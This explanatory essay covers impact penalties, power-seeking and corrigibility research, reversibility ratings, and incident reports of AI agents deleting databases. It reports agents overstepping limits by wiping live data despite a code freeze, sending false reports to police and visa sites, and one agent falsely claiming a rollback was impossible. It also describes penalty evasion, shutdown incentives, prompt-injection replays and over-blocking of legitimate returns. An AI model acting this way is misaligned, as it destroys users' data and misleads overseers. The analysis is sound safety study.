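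In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase that reward, then trained on its real task while the penalty slowly rose. They compared this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning method, without a penalty.

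| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among randomly appearing cells | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. An agent penalised for changing any cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the still tasks, though it earned less reward. On tasks where cells appeared at random, that agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

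Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. They also tested the agents mainly in the environments where the agents had trained. The penalty shapes what an agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes while learning, which matters if it trains in a real factory.

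### When the penalty stops everything

An agent can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore the full *λ*, and the net reward is 1 − *λ*. If *λ* is above 1, the agent never finishes. In SafeLife, a moderate increase in the penalty weight made the agent more cautious, and larger increases made it stop moving.

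The problem gets worse in a chaotic world. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so the future with the action differs greatly from the future without it. The formula penalizes changes whether or not they are harmful, so a heavy penalty stops the agent from walking across a room, while one light enough to allow walking may also allow the agent to cause a hurricane. This problem is greater for more capable agents, since they can foresee more of the consequences.

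Armstrong and Levinstein's answer was to describe the world coarsely. A system that forecasts online sales, for example, doesn't need to model each customer. But coarse descriptions still include the weather. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may change how it represents the world, in which case its designer no longer chooses the level of detail.

Counting states also misses what people value. Suppose a world contains a crate that can stand in any of 20 places and a person who is either alive or dead, which gives 40 combinations. If the crate gets stuck, only two remain reachable, a loss of 95%. If the person dies, 20 remain, a loss of 50%. An agent penalized for lost relative reachability would therefore sacrifice the person to keep the crate movable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback, which would fix this example. But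 somebody would then have to find out what people care about, which is work the penalty was supposed to save.

### Attempts with language models

According to the 2025 paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, impact measures were still limited to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the designer to observe the state of the world. An agent that browses the internet and sends messages affects far more than anyone can record.

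*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids part of this problem by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The differences between the two scores are added up across overseers to give a penalty, which overrides the agent's preferred action only when it outweighs the agent's expected gain. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger model set up to misbehave, and in text-based games the method substantially reduced ethical violations.

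It also sets the penalty weight automatically. After each action the weight changes by

*η* × (*ℓ* − *α*)

where *ℓ* is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the violation rate the user will accept, and *η* is the step size. With *α* at 5%, one violation raises the weight as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate then stays near or below the target, provided that a high enough weight makes the agent safe. This suits mistakes that people can repair. With an irreversible disaster, the system becomes more cautious only after the disaster, and the average counts it as one violation among many.

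Developers can also train a model directly on what its actions do. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, labelled software tools by their effects and trained small language models to ask before any irreversible call, such as deleting an event or sending an email. The success rate of one model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. The habit of asking carried over less well than these figures suggest. Models that hadn't seen the labels tied it to particular tool names and lost much of it when the tools changed.

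*HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much a model will give up to avoid killing an animal in its way, which is similar to what an agent gives up by taking the detour in the box example. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A single penalty weight for "impact" would not capture this difference, which the models' developers probably did not intend.

### Whose options does the agent keep?

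The formulas measure what the agent can reach or achieve as a proxy for what remains possible for people. But an agent can keep its own options open by limiting people's, as a guard does to prisoners by keeping every key.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect agents to keep their options open. It defines power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. Imagine an agent at a fork where the left path leads to one ending and the right path to three. If each ending gets a random value from the same distribution, the best ending is on the right with probability ¾, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal will usually go right. Shutdown resembles the left path, because it leads to one ending while staying on leaves many available. The paper proves that in environments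 with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour for most goals keeps the larger set of options open.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that goals are chosen at random. Training selects goals, or habits that resemble them, in a way that is far from random. Thorstad makes the same objection to Krakovna and Kramár's result on shutdown. Turner has since argued that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that pursue reward, so theorems about optimal behaviour may be of little use for understanding trained systems. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found that agents with random desires tend to favour choices that leave them more options later, but found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. The theorem also concerns an agent on its own. Whether keeping its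 options open reduces other people's options depends on the situation, as it does with the guard's keys.

The theorem is still a reason not to reward an agent for keeping its options open, since doing so would directly instil a tendency that may or may not arise by itself. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much influence language model agents have over what happens next, to judge their abilities. It warns that optimising for this quantity could encourage unsafe exploration.

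AUP differs in penalising the agent for gaining power as well as for losing it, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes it for that reason. But as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may have distant effects that don't register in its auxiliary goals. A factory robot whose auxiliary goals all concern the factory floor incurs no penalty for what its waste does to a town downstream. In 2020 Armstrong described a more deliberate evasion, in which the agent builds a second machine to do the work and has it hold the agent back. The agent's own abilities stay unchanged, so it incurs almost no penalty, while the second machine can act without restriction.

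### Ranking reversibility below obedience

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes an impact penalty one of an agent's five goals, rather than relying on it to keep the agent under control. Each goal has a weight large enough to outrank those below it. The weights in the table are an invented example that satisfies his conditions, assuming the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1.

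| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 34 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | 0 if it works as before, down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Reversibility | 0 for no impact, down to −1 | 21 |
| The task | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The agent would lose 2 × 34 = 68 points by acting without approval, and could gain at most 67 in return (44 for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 2 for the task). Likewise, even the smallest impact penalty is 2.1 points, slightly more than the 2 points the task can earn.

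The reversibility score is a version of AUP for an agent that can't observe everything. It measures how much an action changes the agent's expectations about its auxiliary goals. Nayebi ranks it below obedience. The order matters because shutdown greatly changes what the agent can achieve, so an agent that put reversibility first could have a reason to refuse it. With obedience first, the reversibility term guards against permanent changes that nobody has approved, but people can still order the agent to make a permanent change.

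Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises this total always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone and tells the truth. It then chooses the course with the least impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof assumes that a course with no impact is available. He also proves that no ordinary reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility across a class of environments in which the agent may rewrite its own reward. But his weighted total is also a single number, and the one-round game contains no action that rewrites it.

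Designers would have to estimate the five scores, so Nayebi extends the result to imperfect estimates. The chance of a failure is at most a constant times the combined error in the scores and in the agent's planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 points allows failures up to 11% of the time. Wider gaps between the weights reduce the constant.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because misbehaving now might pay off later. It depends on the discount factor *γ*, the value of a reward one round from now as a fraction of the same reward today. The proof requires the safety margin for each goal to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi notes that once *γ* reaches one half, larger weights alone cannot achieve this, and suggests capping the rewards. His ranking makes the condition stricter still. If *w* is the weight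 on reversibility, its margin is at most *w*. All four safety weights are at least *w*, and each later reward could swing by twice their sum, so the possible later gain is at least

8*w* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

This is smaller than *w* only if *γ* is below one ninth, but the agents in the AUP gridworlds used a *γ* of 0.996. Without a tighter cap on later rewards, the theorem covers only agents that heavily discount rewards after the current round.

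Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever break the rules, although checking is feasible over a fixed number of steps. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes another approach, converting nearly any goal into one that accepts correction. The agent estimates the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal without penalty, and pursues that estimate while disregarding the longer term. It therefore gains nothing by blocking changes. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models that received the goal as a written instruction.

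None of this by itself makes an obedient agent beneficial. Nayebi proves that people lose nothing on average if switching the agent off at the start does no harm on average and the overseer always stops the agent when its action looks worse than shutdown. When these conditions fail, an obedient agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its off switch working, but it still takes the harmful action.

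## AI agents that delete, send and publish

Researchers have mostly tested impact penalties in small simulated worlds. Meanwhile, companies give AI agents access to live databases, mailboxes and websites, sometimes with little more than a written instruction to be careful. Since 2025, several of these agents have destroyed data or affected people uninvolved in the work. How much data the owners recovered depended mainly on what copies existed, who could access them, and whether anyone knew about them.

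### What agents deleted, and who got it back

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a programming agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists this claim as incorrect, and Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

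The Stack found that Replit's own quick-start documentation described the rollback feature, including its ability to reverse database changes. Lemkin could therefore undo the deletion easily, but he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund and promised to separate test databases from live ones, according to SFist (2025).

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent had found a mismatch in some login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that one call to the hosting company, Railway,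 took nine seconds to wipe the database and its recent backups, which were stored on the same volume. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the agent's access token worked across environments.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of PocketOS's customers could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. Jer Crane, the founder, had a usable backup from three months earlier and spent hours with customers rebuilding newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway first indicated that it could not recover anything. A few days later it restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, but by then Crane and his customers had lost days to emergency work.

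According to a summary on daily.dev, Railway has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. In the earlier numerical example, this brings the undo cost *c* close to zero for anyone who notices the mistake within that time. The window is too short for cases like that of Wiener's factory owner, who noticed after six months.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test version and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups saved only part of the data.

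Some reports may blame an agent too quickly. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* until 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent on the production company's server had deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 investigated and blamed human error. Either way, the backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can edit the season again, which would take several hundred days of work according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

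AI agents being tested have also reached real outside systems, as Anthropic acknowledged in a report that same month. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, a Romanian article about the television season, reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* adds that agents submitted 20 incomplete false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Backups don't help in these cases because officials may already have read what the agents sent.

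### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. It rates 536 tools (functions that software offers to an agent, such as "create file" or "send message"). The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools |
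|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or another organisation, or effort without a known limit | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
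| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of these tools are harmless because they only read. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are in R4. Each tool counts once in these shares, though agents may use some tools far more than others.

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By this standard the Replit deletion was close to R1, since Lemkin could run the rollback himself. The PocketOS deletion was R3 because only Railway could recover the volume, though anyone rating it beforehand would have had good reason to choose R4. The false tip to the police was R4.

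The class also depends on the details of a call. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can trigger a function that changes data, so Waghmare and Sufi do not accept SELECT alone as proof that a query only reads. They put any call that their system doesn't recognise in R4.

Many tools already carry labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes, the results differed from the ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The labels have no equivalent of R2. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask. It would have to ask only under the ratings for 20 of them, and only under the makers' labels for the other 41.

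The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Of these ratings, only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft rated restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. The two sets of ratings therefore differ most over this class, which lets an agent change things without asking first. The disagreement was partly about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it, which cannot be determined from a tool's name.

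### Replaying old runs

To find out when their rules would make an agent pause, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded test runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

The guard tracks what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every call that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

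| Rule for pausing | Linked attack actions it would pause, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard does better than the simple read/write rule only because of how it treats web visits, and it loses that advantage if those visits count as ordinary reading. An agent can pass on data in the web address it requests, so a step that looks like reading may publish a secret.

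A pause also does not prevent the action if the user clicks "yes". The recordings cannot show what a person would have decided, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi did not test a live deployment and do not claim to have reduced any real harm.

### Restoring a file without erasing a colleague's work

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a two-paragraph report at ten o'clock and then wrongly rewrites the first paragraph. At eleven a colleague corrects a figure in the second. At noon somebody notices the agent's mistake and restores the saved copy, which removes both the mistake and the colleague's correction. The recovery would still pass a test that compared the file with the saved copy, because the two match exactly.

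Waghmare and Sufi tried this on small test files with three methods of recovery.

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Restore it only if nobody has edited since | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file as it is |

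A three-way merge compares the saved copy with the agent's version to identify what the agent changed, then reverses only that change in the current file. If the colleague has edited the same line, a person has to decide what the line should now contain.

The better baseline is the file as it would be if the agent had done nothing, which includes the colleague's correction. The starting state is the wrong baseline, as it is with impact penalties.

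The same thing happens in databases. If an agent creates a table by mistake and a colleague then adds a row to it, deleting the table erases the row and leaves the database looking as it did before the mistake. In Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, Waghmare and Sufi tested an undo that steps back by one version. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. Replit's rollback also discards every change since the checkpoint, so Lemkin's recovery would have erased more if other people had kept working.

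Whether an action can be undone may also depend on the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved drafts. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. The browsers' settings and the test methods also differed, so the browser may not be the only reason for the different results. An agent that learned in Firefox that closing a tab is harmless could still lose a user's draft in Safari.

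### A message that somebody has read

Once someone has read a message, restoring the earlier state would require making them forget it. Deleting a public post removes the text, but the people who read it still remember it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate every intended disclosure to outsiders R4, and a saved copy does not lower the rating.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes and counts a sent email as compensable, even though nobody can recall it. The paper applies a different standard, under which an action is compensable if some further step, such as sending a correction, leads to an acceptable result. This suits an agent that has given the wrong time for a dinner, since a second email repairs nearly all the damage. But if the agent has sent a patient's records to a stranger, a second email may only draw attention to them.

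The same tool could send both emails, so a rating based only on the tool will be wrong about one of them. Rating every email as irreversible is the safer mistake, but the user then has to approve the message about the dinner too.

### Finding an undo, saving a copy, or paying for repairs

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for a way back before the agent acts. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. Before the agent makes a change, the program searches these notes for a sequence of steps *π* that would reverse it. Each step *u* gets a score *φ* between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

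*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), over all steps *u* in *π*

An exact inverse scores close to 1. A partial remedy scores *w* × (1 − loss), where *w* is the note-writer's confidence and the loss might stand for a cancellation fee. If *w* is 0.9 and the loss is 0.05, both invented values, a booking the agent can cancel for a small fee scores 0.855. Anything that sends information or goods outside scores 0. The program blocks plans that score below 0.8, so a single outside effect blocks a ten-step plan.

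Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The program improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the two stronger ones. On the shop tasks, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered goods, although a customer may well have a right to return them.

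Even the airline gains may have little to do with the program's search for ways to undo a change. In one test, Kang and colleagues had the program accept only exact inverses. The airline notes contained none, so the program refused almost every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 it gained with the full notes. Refusing nearly every change may be enough to help a weak agent that would otherwise make many bad ones. The scores also measure completed tasks, not how much harm the program prevented.

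Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes saving a copy instead of writing an inverse for each tool. Before an agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, a separate process records the old contents where the agent cannot alter them, and the user can later order a rollback. Fokou accepts that this works only within the system's own domain. Sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services may be permanent, so Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions of this kind.

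By default the system keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, which is enough for an agent that edits a few files an hour. But TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. If each file needed its own copy, an agent at that speed would fill the store in about a fifth of a second, and the earliest copies would start to disappear.

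Saved copies may also do little to reduce interruptions for the user. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, saved copies eliminated only one of the 1,904 approval requests in the harmless runs, because only one of those requests was for a suitable edit to a private file.

Zhai and colleagues consider what happens when the user has a change of mind halfway through a task. In one of their tests, an agent was planning an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The cost of adapting has two parts:

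cost = compensation for earlier actions + abandoned work

Under their rule, the agent goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be undone exactly, then plans again from there. Going back further would discard good work, and not going far enough back would leave the conflict in place. In the barbecue test, the agent that followed this rule kept eight steps and compensated for one. An agent that started again discarded nine steps and ran out of time before finishing.

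| What the agent does about the new request | Quality, out of 5 | Wasted steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follows Zhai and colleagues' rule | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Starts again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Knows about it from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

The rule recovered about 60% of the difference between ignoring the request and knowing about it all along. The remaining gap suggests that late information can worsen results even when an agent is good at undoing its work. But the tools were simulated, and a simulated recipient always accepts a correction. Zhai and colleagues also suggest leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. An agent that drafts all the invitations and sends them at the end gives its user the most time to reconsider.

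For files, saving a copy and checking for later edits seems the best of these methods, since it blocks no legitimate work. For bookings and orders, somebody has to know the cancellation terms, the kind of knowledge in Kang and colleagues' notes. Neither method helps with a confidential message, so the agent has to hold it back until someone has checked it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also want models to recognise for themselves when to stop. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Since waiting for people slows down long tasks, it suggests that Claude look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or to make its choices easy to reverse. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tell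 models to consider side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse, and to put more weight on asking first when an error would be serious.

Written instructions did not prevent the PocketOS deletion. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had a rule against running destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. Most people would see that a rule against overwriting a project's history also counts against wiping the company's data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent made the same point and listed the principles it had violated. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked. It does show that the model could apply the rule correctly once somebody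 drew attention to the deletion.

Lemkin's agent also had clear instructions, including one to show him every proposed change before making it. But a few well-known failures don't show how often agents comply, because newspapers rarely report cases where an agent asked before deleting something.

Tests of whether models refuse attacks do not show whether they will avoid destructive mistakes. In Fokou's preliminary trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful action. But no attacker was involved at PocketOS, where the agent misjudged what its command would do while trying to fix a login problem. A rule about irreversible steps helps only if the agent correctly identifies them. Training can strengthen the habit of asking first, but Kovalenko and Redchych found that this habit may not carry over to new tools.

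### The cost of asking

A company could make its agents ask before every action that might be hard to undo. In the replay, Waghmare and Sufi's guard would have asked 1,904 times in the 1,209 runs without an attack, or before about one call in five. Of the 770 of these runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. If each request took a minute to answer, the user would have spent almost 32 hours answering them.

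Whether a request is worthwhile depends on the undo cost. Let *p* be the probability that the action is a mistake, *d* the probability that the person notices, *c* the cost of undoing it, and *k* the cost of answering the request. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *c* > *k*

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is a mistake, the person notices 80% of mistakes when asked for approval, and answering takes one minute. Asking then saves time only if *c*, the time needed to undo the action, is more than 1/(0.001 × 0.8) = 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. So nobody should have to approve an edit that takes five minutes to reverse, but it is clearly worth spending a minute to check before an agent deletes a company's database. If nobody can undo the action, *c* is the value of whatever would be lost.

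These figures are invented, and *d* will probably fall as the number of requests rises. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may not read the next one. If the person notices only 10% of mistakes, the threshold rises to 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Needless requests therefore make the important ones less useful, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding the user with harmless requests. To prevent this, Fokou's system limits how many requests it sends, and it refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes.

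Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving each agent a budget for risk. A contract fixes a safe default for every action in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The agent then pays a charge for doing more than the default:

charge = risk of the action − risk of the safe default

If the remaining budget covers the charge, the agent may act. Otherwise the system blocks the action, uses the safe default or asks a person. With a hypothetical budget of 10 and a charge of 0.1 per routine email, an agent could send 100 emails without asking, but it could never make a deletion with a charge of 50 on its own. Chen also shows that, within the area a contract covers, an agent cannot lower the total charge by splitting an action into smaller ones. Under such a contract, deleting 50,000 files one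 at a time would use as much of the budget as deleting them all at once.

Chen's paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantee holds only if the estimated charges are at least as high as the true ones. A system that mistook the live volume for a test volume, as the PocketOS agent did, would have set the charge for deleting it far too low.

Restricting what an agent can access depends less on such estimates and requires no approval requests. If the agent's access token had worked only in the test environment, its wrong guess would have destroyed nothing of value. But an agent without access to the live system also cannot repair it. For an agent that needs this access, a 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent gives people time to reverse a mistake without interrupting anyone's work.

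## How fast to deploy AI when deployment cannot be reversed

A country whose schools and offices have come to depend on AI has no equivalent of the 48 hours that a hosting company can give customers to recover deleted data. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that once secondary schools use systems like ChatGPT, withdrawing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm students' learning.

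Economists have recently modelled how fast to adopt a technology when its deployment cannot be reversed. Their advice ranges from adopting it gradually over decades to adopting it all at once. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how people find out whether the technology is harmful.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster happens at an unknown date, and the harm then outweighs the benefit in every sector using the technology. Some of those sectors can switch back, but the others never can. Society can learn about the risk only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however many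 sectors have adopted the technology.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

*N* − *O* > *p* × *η* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*δ* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*_N)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *g*_N and *g*_O are their growth rates. A disaster strikes this year with probability *p* and traps the sector with probability *η*. If both happen, the yearly harm is *δ* times *N*. Dividing a yearly amount that grows forever by the discount rate *ρ* minus its growth rate gives its value today. The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being trapped. As years pass without a disaster, *p* falls and *N* grows relative to *O*, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow.

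In a 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors caught by it cannot switch back, and the harm is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. With these values, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched:

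| Years from now | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, except in the early years, when its quick lead over the old technology matters more. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm comes from misusing what the technology can do, so a more capable technology does more damage. A sector that cannot switch back suffers that growing damage in every later year. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500.

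Faster growth also makes the good outcome more valuable, but a sector that waits a year loses only that year's extra output and can still gain all the rest, as in the earlier numerical example.

The result depends heavily on sectors being trapped for good. Suppose instead that a trapped sector has a 5% chance each year of finding a way out. The permanent loss of 71 then shrinks to about 16, and the loss of 500 to about 19. By the formula, every sector should have switched after about 24 years with the slower technology and about 15 with the faster one. Faster progress now calls for faster adoption, so the paradox disappears. It also weakens if the harm is small enough that some sectors would keep the technology even after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman state this condition and ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

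They expect firms to adopt AI too fast, whatever the right pace is, because firms ignore part of the harm to others. Firms may also adopt AI uses in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could come first. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm its firms ignore would correct this, but a government would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set it. A cruder policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

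### When harm shows only in use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, and that the more they use it, the more likely harm is to appear.

His model has two periods, which count equally in this example. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. The expected result in one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a planner who could never learn whether AI is harmful would refuse it. But if people can abandon AI later, adopting it everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. The planner expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, then has a 65% chance of finding AI harmless and gaining 1 in the second, for an expected total of 0.60. Even a somewhat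 pessimistic planner should therefore adopt AI everywhere at once.

If adoption is irreversible, the same step is worth −0.10, since the damage continues into the second period. A partial step is better. If harm appears with a probability equal to the share of the economy using AI, the planner does best by starting with about 46% of the economy. A slightly more optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 30%, would adopt AI everywhere if learning were impossible. With learning, this planner starts with about 58% and waits to learn more before expanding. In Gans's model, when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads pessimists to adopt more at first, and optimists less, than they would without learning.

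Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative "lab learning", because researchers find the harm without deploying the system. He thinks it works well for products such as drugs, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. Researchers can detect a system's direct effects in a laboratory, but not how students, voters or markets will adjust.

### What turns on the source of news and the undo cost

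The same example shows how much these assumptions can change the result. Acting gains 10 and then, with equal chances, either gains another 60 or incurs the undo cost *c*, which is 60 if undoing is impossible. In the second row of the table, the probability of noticing harm equals the share deployed. If people don't notice the harm, they deploy the rest and lose the full 60.

| Source of news | Undoing is free | Undoing costs 30 | Undoing is impossible |
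|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Deploy everything (40) | Wait (30) | Wait (30) |
| Use alone | Deploy everything (40) | Deploy everything (25) | Deploy two thirds (13.3) |

If deployment can be undone without loss, deploying fast is best under both assumptions. In the middle column, the two assumptions lead to opposite extremes, although the possible gains and losses are the same. If the information comes from using the AI, full deployment remains best until *c* reaches 40, instead of 20, and above that the best share to deploy is 40/*c*.

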